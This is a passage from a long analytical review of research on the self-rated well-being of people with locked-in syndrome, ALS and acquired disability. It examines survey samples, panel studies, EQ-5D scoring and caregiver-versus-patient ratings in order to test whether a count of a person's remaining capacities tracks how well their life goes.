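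The interviews took three to four hours, with breaks. The interviewer read each question aloud while the patient saw it on a tablet. Nine patients answered by looking at letters and numbers on a screen, six by blinking, and three by both methods. One could still speak a little.

Their ratings were lower than the French ones. The median on ACSA was +1; 11 of the 19 rated their lives above 0 and eight (42%) rated them below 0. On a depression questionnaire designed for ALS patients, 26% scored in the clinically relevant range and another 47% in a milder range of low mood.

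Five of the patients scored 0 out of 48 on the standard scale of physical function in ALS, so they could not speak or move their limbs. All five rated their lives positively, and none had clinically relevant depression. Only six of the other 14 gave positive ratings. If the eight negative ratings were distributed at random among the 19 patients, there would be about a 4% chance that none came from these five. The results show that people with the lowest possible score can rate their lives as good. They are only weak evidence that people become happier as they lose their last movements, especially as Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues consider the sample too small for reliable statistics.

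The scale leaves out eye movements, and all five could still answer questions, so their capacity was low but not zero. An eye tracker at home would have given them many more options, but only one of the 19 used one in daily life. The others relied on blinking, so most of them were close to the hypothetical patient who has one yes-no signal and depends on someone else to read it.

### Why the same patient can score well and badly

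The Polish patients also completed the SEIQoL, a questionnaire that lets people decide what counts. Each person names the five areas of life that matter most, gives each a weight and rates their satisfaction with it from 0 to 100. With weights that add up to 1, the score is

SEIQoL = Σ weight × satisfaction

Suppose a man rates his satisfaction with his marriage at 100, his family at 90, his friends at 75, leisure at 50, and his physical health at 10. If he weights these areas 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, and 0.1, he scores 78. With equal weights, he would score 65. He could raise his score above 78 by replacing health with something he still enjoys.

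Seventeen of the 19 Polish patients scored above 50 on SEIQoL, which researchers treat as satisfactory, while only 11 gave positive ratings on ACSA. The gap makes sense if people come to care more about the things they still have, because SEIQoL is meant to reflect changes in a person's priorities, while ACSA is meant to keep their standards fixed.

ALS patients in Germany also reported a good quality of life. In *Eye‐tracking–based assessment suggests preserved well‐being in locked‐in patients*, Linse, Rüger and colleagues (2017) had patients complete questionnaires by gaze, so that no relative had to interpret for them. Eleven of the 30 patients screened completed the study. Linse, Rüger and colleagues (2016) had earlier reported the scores of these 11 in *Direct assessment of psychosocial measures using eye tracking technology in advanced ALS*. They averaged 81 on the SEIQoL and 64 out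 of 100 on the WHO-5, a short questionnaire about recent mood and energy. The WHO-5 average was slightly above the reference score of 60 that Yoshiki and colleagues use, but the standard deviation was 33 points, which is only possible if at least one person scored below 40.

*Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state* (Aust, Linse and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, reported less favourable results for 15 ALS patients, most of whom had little or no measurable movement. The patients' median SEIQoL score was 66, but when they rated their overall quality of life from 0 to 10, the median was 4. Their partners, who lived with them or saw them regularly, gave their own lives a median rating of 5, so the patients did not do clearly worse. Three patients (20%) had at least moderate symptoms of depression, although nearly half the group were taking antidepressants,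 which may have kept that figure down.

Scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.78, so they ranked patients fairly similarly, but their overall levels differed. Aust and colleagues attribute the difference in levels to the areas that patients chose for SEIQoL, and argue that the single question gives more weight to objective circumstances. Most patients named family and marriage, and their median satisfaction with these was 90 and 100, compared with 50 for physical health.

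This explanation is plausible, and it limits what a high SEIQoL score can show. A happy marriage is a real good, and a patient who reports one isn't mistaken, but defenders of capacity-based measures never denied that some parts of a paralysed person's life could go well. ACSA and the single question are more relevant to judging the life as a whole, and both give more mixed results.

### Reviews and recent work

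In *Life can be worth living in locked-in syndrome*, Lule, Zickler and Hacker (2009) reviewed earlier studies and added new data. They identified social support as crucial to keeping a good quality of life for people with ALS. Their review is often cited, but its evidence is hard to assess. In *Understanding Quality of Life for People with Motor Neurone Disease*, Turner, Faull and colleagues (2024) point out that Lule and colleagues did not explain how they selected studies, and that two of the four studies involving ALS or related diseases were unpublished.

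In a more systematic review, Yoshiki and colleagues searched three databases in May 2022 for work published in the previous 30 years. They included 13 studies, nine of them one-time surveys or interviews. The 13 studies used 17 different instruments. Yoshiki and colleagues classed a result as "reasonable" if patients scored at least about as well as the reference score or control group, and most results met this standard. Most of the studies that looked for a link between physical function and quality of life did not find one.

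Three of the four people with EQ-5D scores in a Swedish study scored below 0, which that questionnaire treats as worse than death, but this is unsurprising given its physical items. The Beck Depression Inventory has a similar problem, since physical disability can raise the score by itself. A 2019 conference paper by Bernheim is harder to explain away. It covered about 2,500 patients with various conditions, and locked-in people were a major group with poor results on ACSA, his own scale. Yoshiki and colleagues reply that ACSA may not suit comparisons between groups because it is based on each person's own memories. If so, the good results on ACSA can't support such comparisons either.

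The thirteen studies are less independent than they appear. Five came from France, where the condition is as rare as anywhere else, so the same people may well have taken part in several. The review also needs checking against its sources. It reports that between 27% and 68% of patients had thoughts of suicide or euthanasia, but the 68% seems to be the share of Bruno and colleagues' respondents who *never* had suicidal thoughts.

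More recent publications have mostly been reviews and studies of individuals. Turner and colleagues review 23 papers on people with ALS and related diseases who breathe through a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe. They conclude that these people tend to rate their lives more positively than professionals or relatives expect, though many of them are not locked in. *Locked‐in syndrome* (Hordila, García‐Bravo and colleagues, 2024) tells the life story of a 54-year-old man through interviews with him and his wife, and Zhang and colleagues describe another case. None of these is a new survey on the scale of the French one.

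### People who did not reply

In the French survey, 77 of the 168 people invited did not respond. Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that these may have been the people with the worst lives. The 26 people excluded for incomplete answers had more pain and less education than the rest, both of which are associated with lower satisfaction in other research. But some people who did not respond may have been satisfied with their lives and simply put off by having to answer a long questionnaire by blinking, with a helper who had other work to do.

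We can still calculate limits on the share of happy people among the 168 invited. If everyone who did not reply or gave incomplete answers was unhappy, the 47 happy people among the 65 respondents would make up 28% of those invited. If all the missing people were happy, the share would be 89%. The survey alone can't narrow this range much further. For ratings of +3 or higher, the minimum is 24 out of 168, or 14%.

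A similar calculation for Poland gives 11 positive ratings out of 103 people approached, or 11%. It rests on a very harsh assumption, because some of the 78 who were missing from the start may never have seen the email. Nonrespondents were similar to respondents in their use of feeding tubes and ventilators, and had the same level of dependence. This clinical similarity is somewhat reassuring, but it is a poor guide to mood because physical function and well-being are so loosely related.

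These minimums apply only to people on the associations' lists. Members of a patient association have probably found some stability and social contact, while someone alone in a nursing home may never have heard of the association. Aust and colleagues recruited a more varied group from hospital clinics as well as a patient network. They think the very high scores in the 2017 study came from a sample with above-average well-being. The drop in SEIQoL scores from an average of 81 to a median of 66 roughly indicates how much recruitment could matter, though with samples of 11 and 15 people, some of the difference may be due to chance.

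The later sample was also selective. Aust and colleagues wanted to compare patients with their partners, so they excluded from the final analysis eight patients for whom no relative took part. All 15 who remained were married or had a partner, which is an awkward restriction for a question on which patients rank marriage so highly.

### Answers through a helper

Bruno and colleagues told helpers in writing not to influence the answers, but couldn't check whether they complied. A patient may not want to tell a carer that his life is miserable, and a helper may guess what an ambiguous blink means. The clearest case of caregivers answering in place of patients is the long follow-up by Doble and colleagues, who interviewed one surviving patient and the caregivers of 11 others, so their findings on life satisfaction mostly reflect what caregivers believe.

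This bias could lower or raise the scores. Caregivers often rate patients' lives lower than the patients do, so a helper who substitutes his or her own opinion could easily lower the score. Patients may also feel pressure to protect the helper's feelings, which would raise it. This is probably the greater concern when patient and helper are a couple.

In the German studies, patients answered largely without a helper. In the 2022 study, they completed most of the questionnaires on their own with the eye tracker, while a second researcher interviewed the partner in another room. A researcher watched them complete the more complicated SEIQoL and helped if they had trouble. The patients still reported high satisfaction with family and marriage, and a quarter rated life as a whole 8 or more out of 10. So good ratings do not depend on a caregiver supplying them. But none of these studies put the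 same question to the same patients with and without a helper, so the size of the helper's effect in the French survey remains unknown.

### Did the unhappy patients die?

Bruno and colleagues also raise the possibility that unhappy patients die sooner, for example because doctors may treat their complications less vigorously or because the patients may refuse treatment. A survey of long-term survivors would then find a contented group even if nobody's outlook had improved.

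For stroke patients who have reached a stable condition, this can explain only part of the result. Doble and colleagues found a ten-year survival rate of 83%, so 17 of 100 stable patients would die within ten years. Even if all 17 were unhappy, and 72% of the survivors are happy, at least about 60 of the original 100 were happy or became so. Over twenty years, with 40% survival, the same assumption would lower that number to 29, but half of the French respondents had lived with the condition for eight years or less. The calculation leaves out the many deaths in the first months.

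Selection is stronger in ALS, where people usually need a ventilator to live long enough to become locked in. Turner and colleagues report that 1% of people with ALS and related diseases in the UK receive ventilation through a tracheostomy, compared with 29–38% in Japan. In a country where few people receive it, those who do may be unusually determined to live or unusually well supported.

Many patients in the Polish sample had made no such choice. Twelve of the 17 on invasive ventilation had started it in an emergency, seven of them without any prior information, and Polish law gave them no way to stop. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues found no difference in quality of life between them and those who had planned it, though with so few patients they could have missed a large one. Still, the positive ratings in Poland can't all come from people who had chosen this life in advance.

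### What survives the pessimistic assumptions

Even if everyone missing from the French survey were unhappy and helpers had invented half of the 47 happy answers, about one in seven of the people invited would still have given a rating of 0 or above. That share is far too low to show that most locked-in people have good lives, and the surveys can't show this without assumptions about the people they missed. But it is too high to fit the claim that no one with this condition could sincerely rate life as good. The Polish and German patients who answered by gaze make that claim even harder to defend.

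Many of the French respondents could speak or move, so the evidence against capacity as an account of well-being is narrower than the French total suggests. That evidence comes mainly from happy people who could not speak and from small groups of ALS patients, including the five in Poland at the bottom of the functional scale. The weak relation between movement and ratings is the important result for capacity as a proxy. The surveys are too small to show that there is no relation, and most cover only a narrow range of movement, which makes any relation harder to detect. Speech seems to be more strongly related to ratings, and a measure that counted a regained word and a regained toe movement as equal additions to a person's options would miss this difference.

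It is not always clear whether people who have lost even their eye movements are still conscious. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* (2025) describes two men with end-stage ALS who had lost all communication. Their doctors first suspected complete locked-in syndrome, but the researchers came to favour a disorder of consciousness as the diagnosis. High ratings from people who can blink therefore may not apply to everyone who has lost that ability.

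Brain imaging occasionally makes it possible to communicate with someone who cannot use an eye tracker. Graham describes a man whom doctors had presumed to be in a vegetative state for 12 years. By imagining different tasks in a scanner, he answered yes-no questions and correctly identified his own name and that of his care worker, whom he had met only after his accident. He also answered that he was not in pain and that he enjoyed watching hockey on television. In principle, four more yes-no answers would be enough to identify any of the 11 points on the ACSA scale.

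## Studies that follow people for years after disability

Asking people once how their lives are going doesn't show whether they have recovered from a low point or never reached one, so researchers have to ask the same people again. Only three of the 13 studies of locked-in syndrome that Yoshiki and colleagues reviewed were longitudinal, and one of those lasted three months. Much larger studies follow people with other disabilities, and several began before their participants became disabled.

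### Six years with the French patients

*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey that began in 2007, when the researchers sent questionnaires to 197 people through the French association for locked-in syndrome. Sixty-seven replied. In 2013 the researchers sent those 67 the same questionnaire, and 39 replied again. Two had died, and the other 26 had dropped out for other reasons. Bruno and colleagues also surveyed members of the association around 2007. Many of the same people may be in both samples, so the 2007 ratings cannot be counted as independent confirmation of the Bruno survey.

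The median ACSA rating was +1.5 among the 46 people who gave one in 2007, and +3 among the 39 who replied in 2013. The two groups only partly overlap, so the higher median does not show that individual patients improved. Of the 30 patients who gave a rating both times, eleven went up, ten stayed the same and nine went down, which is about what we would expect if ratings drifted at random around an unchanged average. Rousseau and colleagues accurately describe 21 of the 30 (70%) as stable or improved, but a patient who answered −4 both times would also count as stable. If all 16 patients who gave a rating only in 2007 had got worse, the share who were stable or improved would be 21 of 46, or 46%.

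The patients had already been locked in for a median of about seven years when the study began, so any recovery in the first few years was over. The results are decent evidence that ratings stay steady in the second decade of the condition, but they don't show how those ratings compare with ratings in the first months after the stroke.

Eleven of the 39 patients got physically worse, which Rousseau and colleagues defined as needing a new feeding tube, breathing tube or urinary catheter, or developing chronic pain. These patients rated their lives at 0.8 on average in 2013, compared with 1.6 for the others. If worsening made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 44% of the time (p = 0.44). But groups of 11 and 28 are too small to rule out a real effect. The published averages and standard deviations suggest that the true average for patients who got worse could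 be anywhere from about three points lower to more than one point higher than for the others. Detecting a real gap of 0.8 reliably would have taken roughly 200 people in each group, and the researchers had 197 people on their whole mailing list.

This comparison is also a poor test of capacity-based measures because eight of the 11 had developed chronic pain, which can make life much worse without removing any options.

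Two other results bear more directly on capacity, and both go the way a capacity-based measure would predict. Patients who used a yes-no code in 2013 gave a median rating of +2, compared with +3 for those who did not (p = 0.02). Patients who could get around on their own in an electric wheelchair in 2007 gave a median of +3 six years later, compared with −0.5 for those who couldn't (p = 0.07). Neither association was significant after Rousseau and colleagues adjusted for other variables. With so few patients, the lack of significance is weak evidence that there was no effect. It is also questionable that they adjusted the 2013 result for suicidal thoughts, because if being limited to yes and no drives some people to think of suicide, the adjustment removes part of the harm they were looking for. On the other hand, they tested so many variables that one or two were likely to reach p < 0.05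 by chance.

Rousseau and colleagues also did not record whether the patient or a caregiver filled in each questionnaire, and they suspect that the people who dropped out had more severe problems.

Doble and colleagues followed their 29 American patients for longer, 11 years, and their patients were younger at the start, about 34 on average. A third of them had locked-in syndrome because of an injury rather than a stroke. Yoshiki and colleagues describe the later circumstances of 13 of them, of whom eight lived with their families and four communicated by computer. The number on ventilators fell from seven to two and the number with feeding tubes from 19 to six, partly because some patients had died. But caregivers answered for nearly all the patients, so the study can't show how patients' own ratings change.

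### Accident victims and lottery winners

No one in these studies had rated their life before the paralysis. The most famous study of adaptation, by the psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues in 1978, compared lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents and a control group. It also lacked earlier ratings and relied on participants' memories of how happy they had been. The paper is the usual source for the belief that winners and paraplegics both end up about as happy as they were before.

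The paper contains no such finding, as the philosopher Avram Hiller (2023) points out in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*. Twenty-nine people with spinal cord injuries rated their happiness before the accident at an average of 4.41 out of 5, and their happiness about a year after it at 2.96. The drop was large, but smaller than Brickman and his colleagues had expected, and the average stayed above the midpoint of the scale. If the accident victims idealised their past, the real drop was smaller. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, add that the accident victims were significantly less satisfied than the controls. The lottery winners scored higher than the controls, but with such small samples the difference was not statistically significant.

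### Household panels

A household panel interviews the same thousands of people every year. Some of them become disabled during the study, so researchers can compare their ratings from before and after without relying on memory.

The psychologist Richard Lucas used two such panels in a 2007 paper. In Germany, 679 people who acquired a long-term disability rated their life satisfaction for about seven years before it and seven years after. In Britain, 272 people did so for about three and a half years before and five after. Life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the panel and the severity of the disability, and then recovered very little. On the British scale of 1 to 7, this is roughly half a point to 1.6 points. Loss of work and income explained only a small part of the fall. Lucas could detect adaptation in his data where it happened. According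 to the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*, most people returned to their earlier level of satisfaction within a couple of years of getting married.

Oswald and Powdthavee analysed the same British panel and reached a different conclusion. They counted people as disabled if a disability kept them from working, and as severely disabled if it also kept them from doing one or more everyday activities, such as climbing stairs, dressing or walking for ten minutes. People without a disability had an average life satisfaction of 5.28, the moderately disabled 4.69 and the severely disabled 4.05.

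To estimate adaptation, they fitted an equation that, in simplified form, is

LS = α₀ + α₁D + α₂P + α₃(D × P) + other factors

LS is life satisfaction. D is 1 if the person is disabled now and 0 otherwise, and P is the share of the previous three years spent disabled. Someone newly disabled has D = 1 and P = 0, so the effect on their satisfaction is α₁. For someone who was also disabled throughout the previous three years, P = 1 and the effect is α₁ + α₂ + α₃. If this sum is closer to zero than α₁, people have adapted.

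For severe disability, the estimates were −0.600 for α₁, −0.055 for α₂ and 0.249 for α₃. The initial loss of 0.60 points therefore shrank by just under a third, to about 0.41. However, the results depended heavily on the statistical method.

| Severity, method and sample | Newly disabled | Disabled for the previous three years too | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, fixed effects | −0.41 | −0.20 | 52% |
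| Severe, fixed effects | −0.60 | −0.41 | 32% |
| Severe, fixed effects, only people interviewed every year | −0.64 | −0.23 | 64% |
| Moderate, random effects | −0.63 | −0.77 | none |
| Severe, random effects | −0.96 | −1.06 | none |

A fixed-effects model compares each person only with the same person in other years, while a random-effects model also uses differences between people. Oswald and Powdthavee think Lucas's method was closer to a random-effects model, but they admit they can't fully explain the disagreement.

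In a later British study, *The dynamic effects of becoming disabled on work, wages and wellbeing*, Dickson, Skinner and Forrester-Jones (2024) found that people who went on to have long spells of disability already had worse well-being before the disability began. This is a reason to prefer fixed effects here, because in a model that compares these people with others, some of the earlier difference in well-being will look like a failure to adapt.

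Oswald and Powdthavee also tracked 61 people with at least five consecutive years of satisfaction ratings. Their average rating was about 4.8 in the two years before disability, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later. In an even smaller group disabled by accidents, satisfaction fell by nearly two points and then recovered slightly more than half of the loss. Disability from an accident is the closest comparison in the panel to a sudden stroke, but the margin of error for this group is very wide.

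Response shift, a change in how people use the rating scale, might explain the recovery in these ratings. Oswald and Powdthavee reply that people who have been disabled for a long time still rate their lives lower, which would be odd if their use of the scale had changed completely. That is a fair point, but a partial change could still produce a partial recovery. Their better evidence is that scores on a questionnaire about psychological distress also recovered.

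### Newer panels

More recent work mostly supports a large drop in well-being with some recovery. Dickson and colleagues combined British data from 1991 to 2018 and measured distress on a scale from 0 to 36, where higher is worse. Distress rose sharply in the year disability began, then levelled off or fell slightly, but did not return to its earlier level. People with a current disability averaged 16.2, compared with 10.5 for people without one. However, people who later became disabled already averaged 12.7, so a good part of the gap was there before the disability.

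In *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, Stockel (2023) studied 9,543 people in Britain after the onset of a long-standing illness or disability. Life satisfaction and self-rated health both fell a lot at first. These drops shrank over time, more for life satisfaction than for health. This difference makes it harder to believe that people just become more generous with all their ratings.

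Some researchers find that life satisfaction recovers completely after disability. Pagán-Rodríguez (2011), in *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, found that working-age German men eventually returned to their earlier level. Hiller discounts this result because the analysis kept people in the disabled group even if they stopped being disabled after the first year. A 2012 follow-up also counted people as disabled if they had reported poor health for two years running, and they made up 63% of its disabled sample. Many of them may have regained their health. Such changes in disability status are a serious problem in panel data generally. In the data that Dickson and colleagues used, people who reported a disability at one interview reported it again at the next only 57% of the time. Still, *Can time heal all wounds*, a study of older people, also found a full return in life satisfaction,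 though not in self-rated health, so complete recovery may be real in some groups.

Australian data are less encouraging. Lucas and Chopik (2021), in *Testing the Buffering Effect of Social Relationships*, found a large decline in life satisfaction after the onset of disability, and the decline was no smaller for people who had more social support beforehand. People with more support after the onset did have a smaller decline, but this is hard to interpret because people who cope well may find it easier to keep their friends. The same caution applies to the finding that contented locked-in patients have good relationships.

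Personality seems to matter too, as Bruno and colleagues suspected for locked-in patients. Boyce and Wood, in *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation*, found that agreeable people regained more of their lost satisfaction, and did so faster. They used personality scores from before the disability, so the disability can't have caused the difference.

These papers are less independent than their number suggests, because most of them draw on the same few surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia.

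### Good lives that are worse than before

Hiller searched for studies since 2000 that compared disabled and non-disabled people in general, and found ten in Western countries. Nearly all of them found lower well-being among disabled people, but Hiller also concludes that disabled people in wealthy countries typically live good lives. The evidence for this conclusion is a bit weak in places, because it is sometimes only an average just above the midpoint of a scale. In one British analysis, for example, people with at least four years of serious disability averaged 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 7. An American survey from 1990 is more persuasive, because more than two-thirds of its disabled respondents said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives.

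Hiller's two conclusions are compatible. The 61 people whom Oswald and Powdthavee tracked lost more than a point of satisfaction, regained about a third of what they lost, and ended slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Stressing either the recovery or the loss can be an accurate way to describe them.

The locked-in results also fit this pattern if we allow for timing. Panel studies interview people as disability disrupts their lives, whereas Rousseau and colleagues studied their patients years later. The samples also barely overlap. The British panel initially recruited people living in private households, and locked-in syndrome is so rare that a panel of 10,000 adults would probably not include a case. We therefore can't use a panel average to infer how locked-in people feel, or use their ratings to reject the panel average.

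Averages also hide a lot of variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two hypothetical life-saving operations with different side effects. One moderately restricts everyone's movement, while the other leaves 98% of patients unharmed and 2% totally paralysed and in severe chronic pain. The average harm might be the same, yet patients could reasonably strongly prefer one operation to the other. Outcomes were uneven in the French follow-up, where the median rating in 2013 was +3 but the mean was only about 1.4, because a minority of patients rated their lives very low.

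### How good a proxy is capacity?

The panels support capacity as a proxy for well-being more than the locked-in surveys do. In the 1990 American survey, 86% of people with slight disabilities were satisfied with their lives, compared with 80% of those with moderate, 61% with somewhat severe and 49% with very severe disabilities. In a doctoral thesis on British data, Poole (2022) measured severity by the number of areas of life in which a person had substantial difficulties, which comes close to counting lost options. Severity measured this way was the largest driver of changes in well-being after disability began. Both studies cover a much wider range of severity than the locked-in surveys do.

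A proxy can misstate the size of a harm even when it gets the direction right. Suppose a designer valued lost capacity by the drop in satisfaction when people first become disabled. On Oswald and Powdthavee's fixed-effects estimates, this would overstate the harm after three years by about half for severe disability and by a factor of two for moderate disability. The overestimate would be largest for the people who had adapted most.

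However, some of what researchers call adaptation may be regained capacity. Oswald and Powdthavee give the example of a blind person who learns Braille and then reports being happier. A good capacity-based measure would count the new skill and so get this case right. Oswald and Powdthavee answer that other people in the sample were getting physically worse, which would have the opposite effect. To settle this, a panel study would have to record what people can do each year in much more detail than whether they can climb stairs.

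More severe disability may go with lower well-being partly because of fatigue, pain and poor sleep. Hiller describes a study of 21 European countries in which vitality, roughly how energetic people felt, explained more of the gap in emotional well-being than work or social contacts did. In a later summary, *How Disability Affects Well-being* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Hiller notes that pain and poor sleep play a large part in multiple sclerosis, spinal cord injury and rheumatoid arthritis. These problems often come with lost function, so a count of a person's options will partly track them by accident. An AI system that relied on the count might give an exhausted person in pain many new things to do and wrongly expect them to feel much better.

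Social barriers don't cause the same trouble for a capacity-based measure. In a British study that Hiller reviews, differences in social circumstances accounted for 73% of the gap in well-being between disabled and non-disabled people. Philosophers care a great deal whether the harm comes from the body or from society, but the measure can be applied without settling that question. A flight of stairs and a paralysed leg both lower the score if they keep someone out of a building, and a ramp raises it by letting them in.

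The results hardest to reconcile with the proxy come from people born disabled. In a 1992 study that Hiller cites, average life satisfaction was 5.30 for people with congenital disabilities and 4.97 for people with acquired ones. Some studies of adults with cerebral palsy or spina bifida find them as satisfied as anyone else. A measure based only on what a person can do now would give the same score to someone who has never walked and someone who stopped walking last year, if their options were otherwise equal. The evidence is mixed, because children with these two conditions often report lower well-being, and people with spina bifida tend to die young, so surveys of adults include only those who survived. But if the difference is real, much of the harm comes from losing abilities one has built a life around. An AI system would then have reason to take more care over removing an option than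 the effect on the current score would suggest.

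## Interviews and comparisons with outsiders' ratings

The panel studies measure how much satisfaction people lose and regain, but they don't show what people mean when they call a life good. To find out, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox*. A small majority (54.3%) of those with moderate to serious disabilities said they had an excellent or good quality of life.

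The people who rated their lives well and those who rated them badly largely agreed that quality of life depends on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on good relationships with the people and surroundings in their lives. Presumably only the contented people had achieved this. This explanation is hard to test, because someone who is miserable for any reason will probably feel that life is out of balance. Still, physical options don't determine whether a person has close relationships, which can last even when nearly all those options are gone.

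Koch (2000) rejected the name "disability paradox" in *The illusion of paradox*, a reply in the same journal. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed only disabled people, so their interviews can't show how far outsiders are wrong. That requires studies that ask disabled people and outsiders the same question.

### What locked-in people describe

Few researchers have asked locked-in people about anything other than their mood and health. Yoshiki and colleagues include one French study, by Marie-Christine Nizzi and colleagues, that asked 44 patients living at home about their sense of identity, how they saw their bodies, and meaning in life. The patients answered by blinking. Citing the same study, Hordila and colleagues write that communication is the only way these patients can still act, and that patients can feel that other people treat them as objects.

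The Spanish man whose life story Hordila and colleagues tell had the same complaint. A visitor asked his wife whether he liked motorcycling, although he could have answered by nodding. He had a stroke in 1999, three months after his wedding, and his family hid the prognosis from him until he worked it out for himself. His doctor dismissed his small movements as spasms, but his wife correctly recognized them as deliberate. He calls the day they found a way to communicate the best of his life.

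He now works a computer with one finger and has written two books, which he says helped him accept his situation. But he moved into a residence because he felt he was a burden on his wife and parents, and he avoids funerals because he can't control his crying. He says he is generally happy because the computer lets him "look less shabby than I really am". An option-counting formula would treat the use of his finger and the computer as large gains, but it has no obvious place for his feeling of being a burden.

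All four people interviewed for *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* said that others didn't treat them as adults, and spoke slowly and loudly as if they couldn't understand. A relative of one said that just being able to nod earned the person more respect. A nod adds little information to a blink that already means yes, so a formula would not count this improvement unless its model included how other people react. In another interview, a relationship with a daughter that had got worse since the stroke was described as the worst thing that had happened.

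Interviews can also mislead, because the people who give them tend to be doing fairly well. Undark's *Locked-in Syndrome and the Misplaced Presumption of Misery* opens with Julio Lopes, who had a stroke in 1993 and says he is happier than he ever thought possible in his situation. He has a flat in Paris, round-the-clock care and government financial support. In a comment below the article, a reader described being temporarily locked in after a drug reaction and said that a nurse had assumed the patient was losing awareness and walked away. The reader reported 33 years of post-traumatic stress and said they would rather die than go through it again. Nobody can check the anonymous comment, but a survey of stable patients who can communicate using a code would never reach someone in that position.

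### Why the EQ-5D puts paralysis close to death

The EQ-5D questionnaire converts five answers about health into a single score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. The weights given to the answers come from members of the general public, who imagined various health states and judged how many years of life they would give up to avoid them. The score therefore combines a patient's description of their own health with outsiders' opinions of it.

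Researchers identified ten locked-in patients in Sweden, but only four have EQ-5D scores. Those four also rated their own health on a scale and completed a questionnaire with a section on mental health.

| Patient's situation | EQ-5D index | Own rating of health (out of 100) | Mental health (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home; blinks and uses an alphabet board | −0.429 | 2 | 60 |
| Lives alone with assistants; alphabet board | −0.166 | 50 | 76 |
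| Lives with family; some speech, walks a few steps with support | 0.122 | 100 | 92 |
| Lives with family; blinks and uses an eye tracker | −0.166 | 40 | 76 |
| Average of a Swedish stroke group | 0.44 | 63 | 63 |

The standard British weights reproduce all four scores exactly. Starting from 1, the score for full health, they subtract 0.314, 0.214 and 0.094 for the worst answers on mobility, self-care and usual activities. They subtract another 0.081 for having any problem at all and 0.269 for giving the worst answer anywhere. These deductions total 0.972, so someone who is fully paralysed but has no pain or anxiety would score 0.028, almost the same as being dead, which scores 0. Moderate pain and moderate anxiety together subtract another 0.194, giving −0.166, the score two of the patients received.

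Three of the four scored below zero on the index, but none described their situation as worse than death. The two who scored −0.166 had better mental health than the average for the stroke group, whose mean index score was 0.44. But they rated their own health lower than that group did, which is reasonable for people who can't move.

The index ranks the four patients in roughly the same order as their own ratings. But all four gave the worst answer on mobility and self-care, so those items can't explain the differences in their index scores. The differences come from pain, anxiety and, for the happiest patient, reporting no problems with usual activities. That patient also had the most movement, so the table doesn't show that movement is unimportant.

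The lowest score may be wrong. The woman in the nursing home reported extreme pain on the EQ-5D but scored 80 out of 100 on the other questionnaire's pain section, where 100 means no pain. If the right answer was "moderate", her index would also be −0.166. Relatives or assistants helped with the answers, so a mistake is possible. But she was unhappy about living in the home, so her low rating of her health may well have been sincere.

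### How well do relatives judge?

Members of the public who rate life with locked-in syndrome have to imagine a condition that few people have seen. Relatives and carers should judge it better, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

Undark describes a comparison led by the neuroscientist Dorothée Lulé in which 89 people with ALS rated their own quality of life, 86 caregivers rated that of the person they looked after, and 102 healthy people rated that of an imaginary patient. Both groups of outsiders underestimated quality of life and overestimated depression. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) reports a wider gap for spinal cord injury. In its figures, 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17% of emergency staff expected theirs would be if they had the injury. The advocacy group Not Dead Yet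 compiled these figures to argue against assisted suicide, so it had reason to choose striking ones.

In Poland, Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues asked the caregivers of their 19 locked-in patients to predict the patients' answers. According to the abstract, caregivers significantly underestimated patients' well-being, but the results support this only for depression, which caregivers overestimated (p = 0.004). Caregivers also underestimated quality of life, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.20).

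The published test statistics suggest that a randomly chosen caregiver's figure for depression would be higher than a randomly chosen patient's about 78% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For quality of life, the caregiver's figure would be lower about 62% of the time, which could be a real error that 19 patients are too few to confirm. The researchers also compared caregivers and patients as two separate groups instead of matching each caregiver with his or her own patient, and this can hide a small but consistent error.

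Averages can be misleading here, as the 15 German couples studied by Aust and colleagues show. On the SEIQoL, partners guessed a median of 58, compared with the patients' own 66. On the single question about overall quality of life, the partners' median guess was 5 out of 10, compared with the patients' own 4. Neither difference was significant, but many individual guesses were far from the patient's own rating. On the SEIQoL, eight partners guessed too low and six too high, with one couple's data missing.

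The patients whose partners underestimated them had much higher scores (median 78) than the patients whose partners overestimated them (median 45). Some of this difference is bound to arise when people guess imperfectly, because a partner who isn't sure will guess somewhere near the middle, which is too low for a very happy patient and too high for an unhappy one. This also helps explain why the same group's 2017 study found that relatives underestimated patients. Relatives' guesses were about the same in both studies, but the patients in 2017 rated their own lives far higher. Studies that recruit unusually contented patients will tend to find that relatives underestimate them.

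Partners did underestimate how satisfied patients were with family life. Among the 13 couples in which both the patient and the partner named family as important to the patient, patients' median satisfaction with it was 90, while partners guessed 70. Seven partners guessed too low, by an average of 26 points, and only one guessed too high. The partners were less satisfied with family life themselves, so they may have assumed the patients felt the same.

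A partner's own state may affect the guess in other ways. Partners with more symptoms of depression gave lower estimates on the single question (a correlation of −0.53), and those with a heavier burden of care gave lower estimates on the SEIQoL (−0.63). Each link appeared on only one of the two measures, and Aust and colleagues ran many tests like these, so I wouldn't rely much on either.

 It is also possible that believing a husband or wife to be miserable is what makes a partner depressed.

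The patients also misjudged their partners' quality of life. Ten of the 15 overestimated it, and the average error was statistically significant (p = 0.012). Seven partners had clinically relevant anxiety, compared with one patient.

Some studies find no gap. *Depression and QOL in patients with ALS* found no significant difference between the ratings of 41 patients and those of their relatives. There is good evidence that strangers are too pessimistic, but close relatives seem to be too pessimistic in some cases and too optimistic in others.

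### Imagining life on dialysis

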